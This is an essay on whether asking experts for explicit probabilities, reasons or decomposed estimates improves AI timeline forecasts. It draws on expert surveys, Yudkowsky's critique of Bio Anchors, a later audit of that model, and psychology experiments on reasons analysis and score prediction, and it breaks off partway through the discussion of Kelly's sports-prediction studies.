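# Does asking experts for explicit numbers improve or degrade AI timeline forecasts?

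## What an expert is asked to do when asked for a number

An AI timeline is a person's beliefs about when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of capability, such as doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Surveys of AI experts about timelines go back to at least 2009. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest, with predictions collected in October 2023 from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. In statistics, elicitation is any procedure that draws out and records someone's uncertain beliefs. In AI surveys it usually ends with explicit probabilities, which are degrees of belief stated as numbers, such as 30%. AI forecasters disagree about whether this procedure makes their forecasts better or worse.

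### Four requests

In an interview with Hannah Fry, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, then roughly two years away, at 50%, according to The Decoder's report *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. By minimal AGI (artificial general intelligence), Legg means an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. The answer contains a probability and a year. An interviewer could also have asked Legg for reasons, or for separate estimates of the steps along the way. People tend to treat these four requests as one, though each could help or harm a forecast in a different way.

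Some survey questions ask experts for a probability. Respondents to the 2019 survey behind *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), for example, were asked "How likely is it that HLMI exists in 10 years?", where HLMI is high-level machine intelligence, a survey term for AI at roughly human level or above. In this fixed-years format, the survey-maker chooses the year and the respondent gives the probability. A percentage is clearer than a word like "possible", which could mean 10% or 60%. But an expert who has no probability in mind may borrow a number from the question, an effect psychologists call anchoring. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, tested this by asking people on training courses about the number of Muslims counted in England and Wales in the 2011 census. Roughly 90 of them first gave the probability that the number exceeded 8 million, then the probability that it exceeded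 2 million. A similar number answered in the reverse order. On average, those who saw the 8 million first gave higher probabilities on both questions. The participants weren't a random sample, but the pattern appeared in nearly all ten courses.

A request for a year can be just as exact, if the person asking supplies the probability. Grace and colleagues did this with half their respondents, asking in how many years a milestone would have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of having arrived (a fixed-probabilities question). In conversation people almost never specify the probability, so it's hard to know what a year means. It could be the single most likely year (the mode), the year by which the event is as likely as not to have happened (the median), or a year by which the speaker would be surprised if it hadn't happened. The mode is a reasonable guess. *Health Opportunity Costs*, a study that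 drew on the judgment of clinicians and policy experts, asked for the mode because experts are generally thought to report it more easily than a median or a mean. For AI, the mode can come well before the median.

Asking experts for reasons differs from asking for a number because it bears on the belief itself, before they attach a probability to it. *Belief Assessment*, an article on the techniques that decision analysts use with experts, separates forming a belief, which takes both reasoning and judgment, from assigning it a probability, which takes only judgment. Writing down reasons might help an expert notice a gap in the argument, but it might also lead the expert to give too much weight to whatever is easy to put into words and lose some of what years of practice had taught. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, analysed 1.7 million words of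 such rationales from a standing panel of AI experts and other forecasters.

The last request is decomposition, in which the expert estimates the parts of a question separately and combines them by arithmetic. The best-known AI examples start from computing power. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes models that project forward from trends in processing power, hardware investment and training computation. There is good data on some of those parts but not on the whole question. But small errors compound when the estimates are multiplied. If five things must all happen and an expert gives each an 80% chance (given that the earlier ones have happened), the product is about 33%. At 90% each it is 59%, so overestimating every part by ten points nearly doubles the answer.

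A list of parts can also leave things out. A commenter on *Broad Timelines* (2026), an essay on AI timelines by the philosopher Toby Ord, gave the example of a project they would expect to take six months, but only four if they wrote it out step by step. The six months allow for delays, including unforeseen ones that nobody would list as a step. The way an analyst divides the question matters too. O'Hagan asked course participants how many medals China would win at the next summer Olympics. Those who saw "less than 60" as a single category gave it an average probability of 0.077, while those who saw the same range split into two categories gave the pair a total of 0.104. The sample was small, and O'Hagan treats the result as only suggestive.

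In practice, experts are asked to do several of these things at once. Members of the expert panel give numbers and write rationales. Grace and colleagues had some respondents predict the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers before asking about the automation of all occupations. This partly decomposes the question, although nobody multiplied anything. So when a forecast from such an exercise turns out badly, it isn't obvious which request caused the problem. Evidence that writing out reasons makes judgments worse would not, by itself, be evidence against asking for percentages.

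### Beliefs spread over years

A 30% chance of human-level AI by 2035 is a subjective probability, meaning a personal degree of belief. It can't be a frequency in a long run of similar cases, because human-level AI will arrive once or never. O'Hagan traces the theory of subjective probability to Frank Ramsey in 1926, with later contributions by Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage. One way to give the number meaning is to imagine an expert choosing between two prizes of equal value. They win the first if human-level AI arrives by 2035, and the second if they blindly draw a red ball from an urn in which 30 of the 100 balls are red. An expert whose probability is 30% has no preference, and one who prefers the first prize has a higher probability.

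On the subjective view of probability, two researchers with the same evidence can give 10% and 60% without either making an arithmetic mistake. Each person's numbers only have to be consistent with one another. For example, nobody should give an event a higher chance of happening by 2035 than by 2040, since anything that has happened by 2035 has also happened by 2040. This view also somewhat weakens a complaint by John Maynard Keynes, who wrote in 1937 that for certain matters there is no scientific basis for calculating a probability. A subjective probability describes how confident a person is, and it may or may not be a useful guide to the world.

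The full answer to "when?" is then a curve. For every year *t* it gives the probability that the event has happened by the end of that year:

F(*t*) = P(arrival in year *t* or earlier)

The curve can only rise or stay level, and it doesn't have to reach 100%, because the event may never happen. The median is the year the curve crosses 50%. Legg's answer to Fry gave one point on such a curve and left the rest unspecified.

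Ord uses a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who is known for expecting advanced AI soon, to show how much a single date leaves out. The forecast is for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its most likely year is 2028, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median is 2030, and the middle 80% of the probability runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. A second forecaster who was certain that such AI would arrive between 2029 and 2031 could give the same median despite having a very different forecast, so anyone making plans would want to know which forecast the median came from.

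A median year can also hide a condition. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), members of the expert panel gave the probability that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. They also gave the year they expected this, assuming it happens at all. The median probability was 80%. Assuming it happens, the experts' median forecasts were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying each by 0.8 removes the assumption and gives 20%, 40% and 60%. The unconditional chance therefore reaches 50% after 2050, at about 2057 on a straight line between the two later points. This calculation is only illustrative, because medians across many people can't be used to recover any one expert's curve. The headline year of 2050 correctly answers the conditional question, but most readers will have the unconditional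 one in mind.

Anca Hanea of the University of Melbourne notes that experts usually give three percentiles, from which an analyst constructs the full distribution. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, re-examined the survey by Grace and colleagues and found that this step can introduce errors. The respondents typed numbers into text boxes and never saw the curves that the analysts later fitted. These curves had two adjustable parameters, so they could pass exactly through two points but not, in general, through three. One respondent had given a 90% chance within 150years, but the fitted curve showed 99.98%, which reduced the chance of a later date from one in ten to one in five thousand. A better fit changed the aggregate little, but the fitting had misstated that respondent's forecast. Adamczewski also recommends reporting at least two points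 on the curve, rather than only the year at which experts reach 50%.

A panel's median also hides disagreement among the experts. Murphy and colleagues found that roughly half of the total variation in the panel's forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from differences between experts.

### Scoring a forecast

Judging whether a procedure improves forecasts requires a measure of how good a forecast is. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a researcher gives a 60% chance that an AI system will pass some test by the end of the year. The score is (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 if the system passes and (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 if it fails.

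The squaring has a purpose. Let *p* be what the forecaster believes and *q* what the forecaster states. By the forecaster's own lights, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

and this is lowest when *q* equals *p*. Someone who believes 60% and states it expects a score of 0.24. The same person stating 90%, perhaps to sound decisive, expects 0.33. The rule rewards people for reporting what they think, provided that they can tell what they think.

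Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 30% chance, about 30% of them happen. People are often poorly calibrated. O'Hagan reports studies in which subjects gave ranges they were 95% sure contained the true value, but as few as 65% of the ranges did. Researchers may have contributed to this gap, because many of these studies asked about almanac facts, such as the lengths of rivers, and a researcher may unconsciously pick surprising ones.

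A forecaster can be well calibrated without being informative. Suppose half of 100 questions turn out yes. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question is perfectly calibrated and gets a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. Another gives 80% to 50 of the questions, of which 40 come true, and 20% to the other 50, of which 10 do. This second forecaster is also calibrated but scores 0.16. It takes many settled questions for the Brier score to show such a difference reliably, and an AI timeline offers few. One can score a forecast curve at 2028, 2029 and 2030, but all three scores depend on the same event.

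### Better than what?

"Numbers improve forecasts" is an unfinished comparison, and people finish it in different ways.

Some people who say that explicit numbers improve forecasts mean that a number is better than a verbal phrase. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) retells the standard cautionary tale, from the planning of the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the probability that Cuban exiles could topple Fidel Castro's government at about 30%. In writing, they told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean that the odds were favourable. Researchers can fairly easily test how much accuracy is lost by using such phrases. They take numerical forecasts, round them to the coarseness of ordinary words, and score both versions. Friedman and colleagues do this,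 starting with forecasts from people who had already stated a number.

Others compare the number with the unspoken judgment that guides a researcher who has never put a percentage on it. They worry that "30%" may leave out something the researcher knows, and that the researcher may then start to trust the 30% over the original judgment. This is very hard to test because an unspoken judgment leaves no record, so there is no *q* to put into the Brier formula. Asking the researcher for one would turn the judgment into a number, and the effect of that step is what the experiment is meant to test.

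Observing what experts do can only partly replace asking them for numbers, because actions depend on stakes as well as beliefs. Ord thinks there is about a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI will arrive within five years, roughly the time a book needs to have an effect, and still thinks a book can be worth writing. Other people plan their work around short timelines because they think their efforts would matter most if AI arrived soon, however likely that is. An observer who inferred probabilities from either choice could be badly wrong.

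The remaining comparison is with the judgment the expert would have formed if nobody had asked, since the question may change the belief itself. This is a different problem from translating a belief badly into a number, because an expert can accurately report a belief that the question has already made worse. In O'Hagan's census exercise, participants who saw 8 million first gave higher probabilities, but the exercise can't show whether they came to believe in a larger number or only reported their old belief badly. Experimenters can learn more by asking one randomly chosen group for reasons or a number, not asking another, and then comparing a later choice or prediction by both groups. They must still infer from those later answers what happened to the beliefs.

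In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, argues that naming particular years harms one's thinking, and he fears that probabilities put into words will be worse than the intuitions they came from. Friedman and colleagues studied predictions that the Good Judgment Project gathered in forecasting tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. They argue that people can make finer distinctions than their words convey, even about world politics, and that vague language loses that information.

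## Yudkowsky's case against naming years, and the forecast he attacked

Yudkowsky wrote *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* as a dialogue in which a character called Eliezer argues with a series of forecasters. Each has worked out a date for human-level AI from some fact about biology. The first is the roboticist Hans Moravec, in 1988, and the last is Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, in 2020. Open Philanthropy's forecast came from a report by Ajeya Cotra, usually called Bio Anchors, whose median forecast for human-level AI was near 2050. Yudkowsky wrote nearly all the lines, so the other side's arguments are mostly his versions of them.

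The post's often-quoted remark that naming years is "cognitively harmful" takes up only a few sentences. Most of the post criticizes the habit of calculating a date from facts that don't determine it. Later data can test that criticism, at least in part.

### Why a good graph doesn't give a date

Yudkowsky does think some things about AI are predictable, including that someone will eventually build AGI. His reasons are that people keep trying, they make slow progress, and the human brain shows that the problem has a solution. He thinks timing is much harder to predict. Some people foresaw powered flight and nuclear weapons long in advance, but others still thought each was fifty years away two years before it arrived. Many people worried about a global pandemic, but none of them could have said that one would start in November 2019.

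For AGI, Yudkowsky argues, the date depends on three factors:

- the computing power available, which rises steadily and is easy to graph;
- what people know about how to build AI, which also rises but is very hard to measure;
- how much computing power they would need at any given level of knowledge, about which we know almost nothing.

Write H(*t*) for the computing power available in year *t*, K(*t*) for the state of knowledge, and R(K) for the computing power required at that state of knowledge. AGI becomes possible in the first year when

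H(*t*) ≥ R(K(*t*))

The left side rises while the right side falls, so the two should cross at some point. Yudkowsky can therefore be confident that they will cross eventually and still say that nobody knows when. Even a forecaster with a perfect graph of H couldn't date the crossing without some idea of R.

Yudkowsky's main example is Moravec, who estimated that the human brain does about 10 trillion operations per second and projected that supercomputers would match it around 2010. They did so in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow. In the dialogue, Moravec defends the method by saying that even a thousandfold error would move the date by only ten years. Yudkowsky answers that the brain figure describes what evolution needed, using methods very unlike an engineer's, and was never an estimate of R. He adds that the brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody expects AGI to arrive once engineers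 can supply a computer with 20 watts.

Commenters under the post objected that Yudkowsky had misread Moravec. They quoted passages from *Mind Children* in which Moravec expected the required computing power to be available in a $10 million supercomputer before 2010, but in a $1,000 personal computer only by 2030. They also quoted a passage where he wrote of human equivalence "in 40 years", which would be 2028. If they're right, it's too early to call the prediction that opens the post a failure.

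Carl Shulman objected more generally, in the same discussion, that computing power probably explains more of the progress in AI than human labour does and deserves most of a forecaster's attention. Computing power had grown by many factors of ten, while the labour going into AI had grown by only a few. Vanessa Kosoy replied that algorithms can improve even when labour grows slowly, because a constant number of researchers still produces a steady flow of new ideas. She doubted that the older methods could match the newer ones with any reasonable amount of extra computing.

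I think the most useful part of the exchange is another commenter's chess data, although it doesn't settle the dispute. Modern software could have won the 1995 world computer championship with about 50 times less computing than the actual winner used. Modern hardware would have cut the cost by well over 1,000 times, so hardware matters more on this measure. But if the goal is to match the standard of play in 2015, software looks far more important, because the 1995 program basically couldn't reach that standard with any amount of computing. So treating better algorithms as a multiplier on computing power, which Cotra's model depends on, is reasonable only in some cases.

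Yudkowsky thinks that widening the range, as many forecasters do in response to this kind of uncertainty, doesn't help when the calculation is about the wrong thing. He illustrates this with a joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. If someone estimates that the minimum is now 200 and that the smartest people are at 190, ten points at 18 months each gives 15 years. The arithmetic is correct, and the law might be true, but the 200 is made up. Guessing it in five different ways and averaging the guesses would give a wide, respectable-looking distribution, but it would still be useless for deciding when to worry.

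### What a year does to the person who names it

The remark about harm comes late in the dialogue, when Humbali, an invented character who champions calibration and humility without understanding either, asks whether Eliezer's timelines are shorter than Open Philanthropy's. Yudkowsky answers that he avoids naming particular years and hasn't tried to translate his intuitions into probabilities, because he fears the results would be "stupider than my intuitions if I try to put weight on them". He is worried about relying on the numbers, which is slightly different from worrying about writing them down.

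Yudkowsky reports no experiment and barely explains how naming years would cause the harm he describes. He also says that thinking about timelines is bad for people's mental health, but that is a reason not to share a forecast, and it would apply equally to an accurate one.

Yudkowsky hints at a mechanism elsewhere in the post. Once a figure like 2010 or 2050 is available, people start from it and adjust, even after someone has shown that the reasoning behind it was bad. He advises throwing out the whole model so that it can't influence you. He thinks caveats make matters worse, because readers will give the final number more authority when it comes from a long, careful report full of alternative calculations.

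Humbali shows how this can happen in an argument between two people. He notices that a shorter timeline packs more probability into each year than Open Philanthropy's forecast does. He concludes that if Yudkowsky might be wrong, he should spread his probability out and move his median later. Yudkowsky replies that a median 50,000 years away would be even more spread out, and so even humbler by this reasoning. Yet it implies something like 99% confidence that nobody will build AGI in the next thousand years, which isn't humble. It seems right to me that you can't tell from doubting a forecast which way to move it, and this point would be hard to make without explicit probabilities.

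Yudkowsky doesn't object to numbers in general. When the search for a sharper model fails, he recommends putting a numerical distribution on what you don't know, as long as you remember that it describes your ignorance. He also accepts that anyone who makes plans is treating some futures as likelier than others, whether or not they admit to having probabilities. He concedes that, by that standard, his own behaviour seems to reveal a median "well before 2050".

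His position across these remarks is roughly that you should have a distribution, expect it to be poor, and not organise your thinking around any one year. For planning, he recommends a policy that doesn't need more than two years' warning. Someone could hold these views and still answer a survey, but he chose not to give a number, so his readers have only the words "well before 2050".

### An estimate that nobody can score

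In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel argues that people shouldn't give Yudkowsky's estimates more weight than those of other smart people who have thought about AI risk for a long time. Much of his evidence is Yudkowsky's old predictions. In an essay last updated around 1999, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive no later than 2010 and expected it to cause human extinction by default. In 2001 he thought that his small team could build an AI that surpassed humans, probably by around 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel says that he cherry-picked these examples, and Yudkowsky was only about twenty when he made the predictions.

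Garfinkel could cite these predictions because they had dates. The 2021 post gives critics much less to use. A commenter on Garfinkel's post quoted the "cognitively harmful" passage and said it dismissed the whole enterprise of forecasting. The commenter argued that people who really want others to pay attention to track records make public bets or answer questions that will resolve soon.

Another commenter defended Yudkowsky by arguing that someone who doesn't publish predictions lacks evidence of forecasting skill but isn't necessarily wrong. That is fair, but a reader who can't examine a forecaster's intuition or check how earlier ones turned out has no particular reason to prefer it to anyone else's.

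The AI researcher Richard Ngo gave a more ambitious answer, also under Garfinkel's post. He argued that in a new field, the main reason to listen to someone is to learn which ideas to take seriously, and that exact probabilities matter much less. Judging people by their misses also favours those who avoid bold claims, because they have less to get wrong. Garfinkel replied that being an innovative thinker and having trustworthy probabilities are separate things, and that people deciding what to work on need to know whether a risk is nearer 5% or 99%. I think Garfinkel's argument is stronger when it comes to timelines, because most people in this debate already take the arrival of advanced AI seriously and disagree about how probable it is in different years.

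Ngo's point about quiet people still matters for elicitation. If critics criticize people for old predictions that named a date, but not people who never named one, experts will learn not to give dates.

*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* also contains a good argument for naming years. Yudkowsky recalls that in 1999 he gave 2020 as the most realistic estimate for an AI that improves itself beyond human level. He defends his teenage self for being "plainly and simply wrong in a way that he noticed", and contrasts this with people who avoid embarrassment by putting wide distributions around a bad median. So naming a year apparently helped him learn something, though it may also have distorted his thinking at the time.

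Readers still disagree about how good that forecast was. One of Garfinkel's commenters listed it among Yudkowsky's bad predictions. Another called it a good one, arguing that someone with a median of 2020 probably put about 30% of their probability in the 2020s, while almost everyone else at the time would have put close to zero there. The commenter had to guess the 30% because Yudkowsky had given no distribution, and any reader who wanted to judge the forecast had to assume one.

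### How Bio Anchors got to 2050

Cotra's report is far easier to check, because it consists of separate estimates that anyone can look up later. The writer Scott Alexander reviews how the estimates turned out in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026).

The report estimates how much computation it would take to train an AI of roughly human ability, then works out when developers will have that much. It is probably the best-known example of decomposition applied to AI. The steps go roughly like this, using the round figures that appear in Yudkowsky's dialogue:

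1. Estimate how much computation the human brain does, and from that the size of an artificial neural network that could match it. The dialogue has a network that performs 10¹⁶ operations per second.
2. Estimate how many updates the network would need in training. The dialogue has 10¹³.
3. Multiply. If each update requires one second's worth of running the network, training takes 10¹⁶ × 10¹³ = 10²⁹ operations. If the AI has to learn from tasks that last a day, each update takes about 86,400 times as much, and the total is close to 10³⁴.
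4. Repeat this for other planning horizons and other biological comparisons, or "anchors". One of them is all the computation done by animal brains over the whole of evolution. Then take a weighted average.
5. Project how fast the supply will grow. In 2020 the most advanced AI model, OpenAI's GPT-3, had taken about 10²³ operations to train. Developers would spend more, chips would get cheaper, and better algorithms would get more out of each operation. Multiplying these three growth rates gives the growth in "effective compute".
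6. Find when the supply reaches the requirement.

The last step is to divide the compute gap by the yearly growth rate, with both on a logarithmic scale. If effective compute grows *g*-fold a year, it takes *n* / log₁₀ *g* years to grow by a factor of 10ⁿ. Alexander describes the gap as about twelve orders of magnitude, or a factor of a trillion. Cotra's growth assumptions came to about 3.6-fold a year, so closing the gap would take 12 / 0.556, or about 22 years. The full model is more elaborate and its median was later, in the early 2050s, but the division shows which inputs matter.

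Of the three factors above, the model represents H with a graph. It treats the growth of knowledge as a steady reduction in the computing power required, and it uses biology to guess how much was required in 2020. Yudkowsky rejected the last two assumptions.

Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a fixed task every two to three years. Yudkowsky doubted that a steady reduction of this kind could describe progress in algorithms. If it did, he calculated, methods from before the deep learning boom began in 2006 could have matched any AI achievement of 2021 with only about fifty times as much computing. He found this very hard to believe. He argued that over thirty years researchers looking for more efficient methods would find one that used computing power in some quite different way, so nobody would ever carry out the enormous training run in the forecast.

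Yudkowsky didn't accept that scaling up the current kind of system would work at all. He suspected that the GPT design, trained in the usual way, would level off not far beyond GPT-3.

He was also suspicious of the 2020 report's median date of 2050. In the 1980s Charles Platt had observed that AI forecasts always seem to put strong AI about thirty years away. When the Open Philanthropy character mentions the assumption about halving times, Eliezer says he had been wondering which adjustable parameter let the model produce a thirty-year forecast.

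### Where the forecast went wrong

Tom Davidson published an updated model in 2023, which added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research. This moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox checked Davidson's assumptions against figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks spending, chips and training runs. According to Alexander, most of Crox's findings also apply to Cotra's model.

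Cotra and Davidson were close on how much companies would spend and how quickly computing would get cheaper, but they didn't account for training runs getting longer. Their big mistake was assuming that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, when they improved by about 200%. Overall, effective compute grew about 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold they had forecast. When Crox put Epoch's figures into Davidson's model, its date for AGI moved to 2030.

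The forecast of 3.6-fold growth included a 1.3-fold gain from algorithms, which leaves about 2.8-fold for the physical supply of computing. The physical supply actually grew about 3.6-fold (the same number as the total forecast, by coincidence) and algorithms contributed a 3-fold gain, so the forecast underestimated both, and algorithms by more.

| Growth assumption | Effective compute, growth per year | Years to cross twelve orders of magnitude |
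|---|---|---|
| As forecast | 3.6-fold | 22 |
| Physical supply corrected | 4.7-fold | 18 |
| Algorithms corrected | 8.3-fold | 13 |
| Both corrected | 10.7-fold | 12 |

On a logarithmic scale, about three quarters of the shortfall came from algorithms.

Cotra had more or less warned people about this. Alexander quotes a note in which she says she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main part of the model. She relied mostly on a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, who took six image-recognition models released between 2012 and 2019 and measured how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, the leading model of 2012. The most efficient needed about 44 times less than AlexNet, so the computation required had halved about every 16 months.

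She then assumed slower progress than this. She reasoned that researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark, but nobody could yet train a transformative model, so improvements in training one would have to come indirectly. She added that some readers might prefer to assume faster progress than this instead.

The adjustment caused some of the error, but not most of it. Halving every 16 months is a gain of about 68% a year, and using that figure unchanged brings the 22 years down to about 18. The rest of the error came from the evidence, which measured progress at matching a 2012 image classifier, an easy task by 2019. Later research found that the measured pace of algorithmic progress differs about tenfold between easy and hard tasks, because researchers have already made most of the available improvements on easy tasks.

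### How much credit each side gets

Cotra's explicit model was more useful than its miss of about twenty years suggests. Because she published more than the year 2050, people could find the faulty part, her estimate of algorithmic progress, and replace it. Some noticed the problem early. The blogger Nostalgebraist pointed out, almost in passing, how little support the estimate had. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, predicted that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed, although he had two more years of data than she did.

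The model could also be checked before AGI arrived. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold, after five years it is about 230 times higher than forecast, and that gap is visible in 2025. A decomposed forecast partly avoids the problem that a timeline depends on a single event, because it contains smaller forecasts that can be proved wrong sooner. Yudkowsky had asked for something like this, saying that a model good enough to produce a median for AGI ought to make some bold predictions about the nearer future. Bio Anchors did make near-term predictions, which were good on spending and chip prices but poor on algorithms.

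None of this would have helped someone who planned in 2020 around a 2050 median. The report gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as those common when Alexander wrote. In the dialogue, Open Philanthropy keeps mentioning its wide ranges, but they weren't wide enough, partly because, as Hobbhahn pointed out, Cotra had entered core variables such as algorithmic efficiency as single values. If she had given equal chances to a 30% and a 200% annual improvement, the simple division would have given even odds of 22 years and 13 years, and early dates would have looked much more plausible. She knew this input was weak, but she mentioned the uncertainty only in the notes and didn't include it in the distribution. Dividing a question into parts can't help much if forecasters state the parts with more certainty than they have.

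The corrected date of 2030 is also uncertain, because Crox's audit replaced guesses about growth with measurements but didn't measure how much computation AGI requires, which Yudkowsky said we know almost nothing about. Alexander finds the anchors plausible in hindsight, partly because the extreme ones cancel out and removing them hardly changes the answer, but he can't tell whether the method was good or just lucky. The date matches what many people now expect, but they have been watching the same trends, so their agreement isn't independent evidence.

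Still, the faster the growth, the less this ignorance shifts the forecast date. At 3.6-fold annual growth, each order of magnitude of error in the requirement shifts the date by 1.8 years, so an error of six orders would shift it by about 11 years. At 10.7-fold growth, the same errors would shift it by slightly less than one year and about 6 years. Yudkowsky therefore overstated his case when he wrote that ignorance of any one factor is enough to invalidate the whole prediction. Whether it does depends on how fast the known factor is changing and on whether current methods can reach the predicted capability at all.

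Yudkowsky's intuition was that Open Philanthropy's timelines were too long, and most forecasters now agree with him. His remark about the adjustable parameter also looks very good in retrospect, since that parameter turned out to be the most wrong. But he expected new paradigms to make the calculation obsolete, and by early 2026 this hadn't happened. Alexander counts one notable change, around 2024, when developers began letting models do much more computation while answering a question, but he judges that it fell short of the kind of shift Yudkowsky meant. Scaling mostly continued to work, and models went well past the level where Yudkowsky suspected the GPT design would stall.

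Alexander gives Yudkowsky credit anyway, for reasoning that covered two cases, both of which lead to shorter timelines. Either deep learning would succeed quickly, or it would be slow and somebody would find a better method before 2050. So far events have followed the first case. Alexander reads the post fairly, since it does allow for AGI arriving soon by something like existing methods. But it's hard to say how much credit Yudkowsky deserves, because "well before 2050" would fit a median of 2028 or one of 2040. Readers could see how far Cotra had moved when she later shortened her own median to 2040, in 2022, but they can't measure a change from Yudkowsky's 2021 intuition that way, or find out which part of it was right.

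The history of Bio Anchors also doesn't test Yudkowsky's more personal worry, that putting a trained intuition into words can damage it. Cotra calculated her 2050 estimate rather than starting from an intuition about when AGI would arrive, and if she did have one, there's no record of it. Psychologists have looked for this kind of damage in laboratory experiments, using much smaller questions.

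## Experiments in which explaining or detailing a prediction made it worse

### Writing down reasons

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, compared 49 college students' preferences among strawberry jams with expert ratings of the same jams. Half of the students first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the rest wrote about their choice of university major. According to the MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, the students who wrote about their majors ranked the five jams with a correlation of 0.55 to the experts, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The correlation was only 0.11 for the students who wrote down their reasons.

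Wilson and Schooler also studied how 243 students chose college courses. Some analysed their reasons, while others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion, measured here by students' evaluations of the courses, than a control group's did. Listing reasons can draw people's attention to the wrong criteria, and going through every attribute can make the options look more alike. An expert who divides a forecast into many parts might likewise end up with an answer that distinguishes less between possible outcomes.

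Taste in jam has no correct answer, so a student who disagrees with the experts hasn't necessarily made a mistake. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues accepted this objection, and in 1993 *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* reported an experiment in which people judged their own choices. The researchers showed 43 women at the University of Virginia five posters: a Monet, a Van Gogh and three humorous pictures, such as a cat perched on a rope. About half of the women wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and then everyone chose one to take home. Of the 21 who had given no reasons, 20 chose the Monet or the Van Gogh, compared with 14 of the 22 who had given reasons. When an experimenter phoned about three weeks later, the women who had given reasons were less happy with their posters on average.

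Wilson and colleagues explain this with the example of someone who likes a Monet at first sight. When trying to say why, that person may find it easiest to say that some of the colours are unpleasant and that a haystack is a dull subject. They then adopt the lower opinion that these reasons imply. Their original opinion returns over the following weeks, but by then they have already chosen a poster they like less. This explanation depends on the original opinion having been a good one, which Wilson and colleagues assume is often true of personal preferences.

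The jam experiment also has weaknesses. Most participants tasted all five jams before explaining any of them, as the MIT Press Reader points out, so they may have relied on a muddled memory. In an early version, five people explained each jam right after tasting it and agreed with the experts more closely, but that sample is too small to be conclusive. Students who had just praised a jam in writing may also have felt they had to rate it highly to look consistent.

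Halberstadt and Levine tested reasons analysis on predictions, which do have correct answers. *Basketball Knowledge Considered Harmful*, a chapter from a guide to predicting the US college basketball tournament, describes their 1999 paper. In 1995 and 1996, self-described basketball experts predicted the winners of the eight games in one round of the tournament. One group listed three reasons for each prediction and picked 65.2% of the winners. The other went with their gut feelings and picked 70.4%, a difference of about 0.4 of a game over eight games.

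Halberstadt and Levine told the second group to use intuition and avoid long analysis, so some of the gap between the groups may have come from that advice helping rather than from giving reasons hurting. Both groups also did worse than the betting market's point spreads, which correctly predicted 78.1% of the winners. A point spread is an explicit number, the margin by which the favourite is expected to win, so the experiment hardly shows that using numbers makes predictions less accurate.

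### Predicting the score before the winner

Yoon, Suk and colleagues (2013) found in *The Devil Is in the Specificity* that people who predict scores are worse at picking winners. Predicting a 3–1 win also means predicting the winner, but it requires answering a harder question. The researchers first studied bets placed through a large Korean sports-betting company between 2008 and 2010 (19 billion bets according to their abstract, 1.9 billion according to the Association for Psychological Science's *When Deciding How to Bet, Less Detailed Information May Be Better*). Customers who bet on exact scores picked the right winner less often than those who bet only on the result.

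Customers choose their own bets, though, and those who bet on exact scores may be hoping for a big payout from an unlikely result. According to Scientific American's *To Win a Sports Bet, Don't Think Too Much*, the gap was especially wide in games that the favourite won. We would expect this if people who bet on scores simply backed favourites less often.

Yoon and colleagues therefore ran three laboratory experiments, with 65, 86 and 100 participants, and randomly assigned people to predict either scores or results. The groups that predicted scores picked fewer winners in all three experiments, but the evidence was fairly weak. If the format made no difference, gaps at least this large would still occur about 2% to 5% of the time. Experts picked more winners than novices, but they too did worse when they predicted scores.

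Kelly (2015), in *Making Detailed Predictions Makes (Some) Predictions Worse*, found several problems with these experiments. Participants who predicted scores earned money only if they got the exact score, which is much harder, so they had less reason to try. They also typed in two numbers rather than choosing a team, so some may have made mistakes.

Kelly and Joseph Simmons ran 19 experiments in which 10,895 people made 415,960 predictions about 724 professional baseball, hockey, basketball and soccer games. The participants were sports fans who signed up through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. In most experiments, everyone picked winners in the same way and for the same reward, usually five cents for each correct pick. Some people first had to predict the score or another detail of each game.

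Kelly called a pick "wise" if it matched the betting market's favourite, whether or not that team won. If a coin is known to land heads 60% of the time, heads is the better prediction even when it lands tails. The favourite won only 57.7% of these games, so the results are weak evidence of who predicted well.

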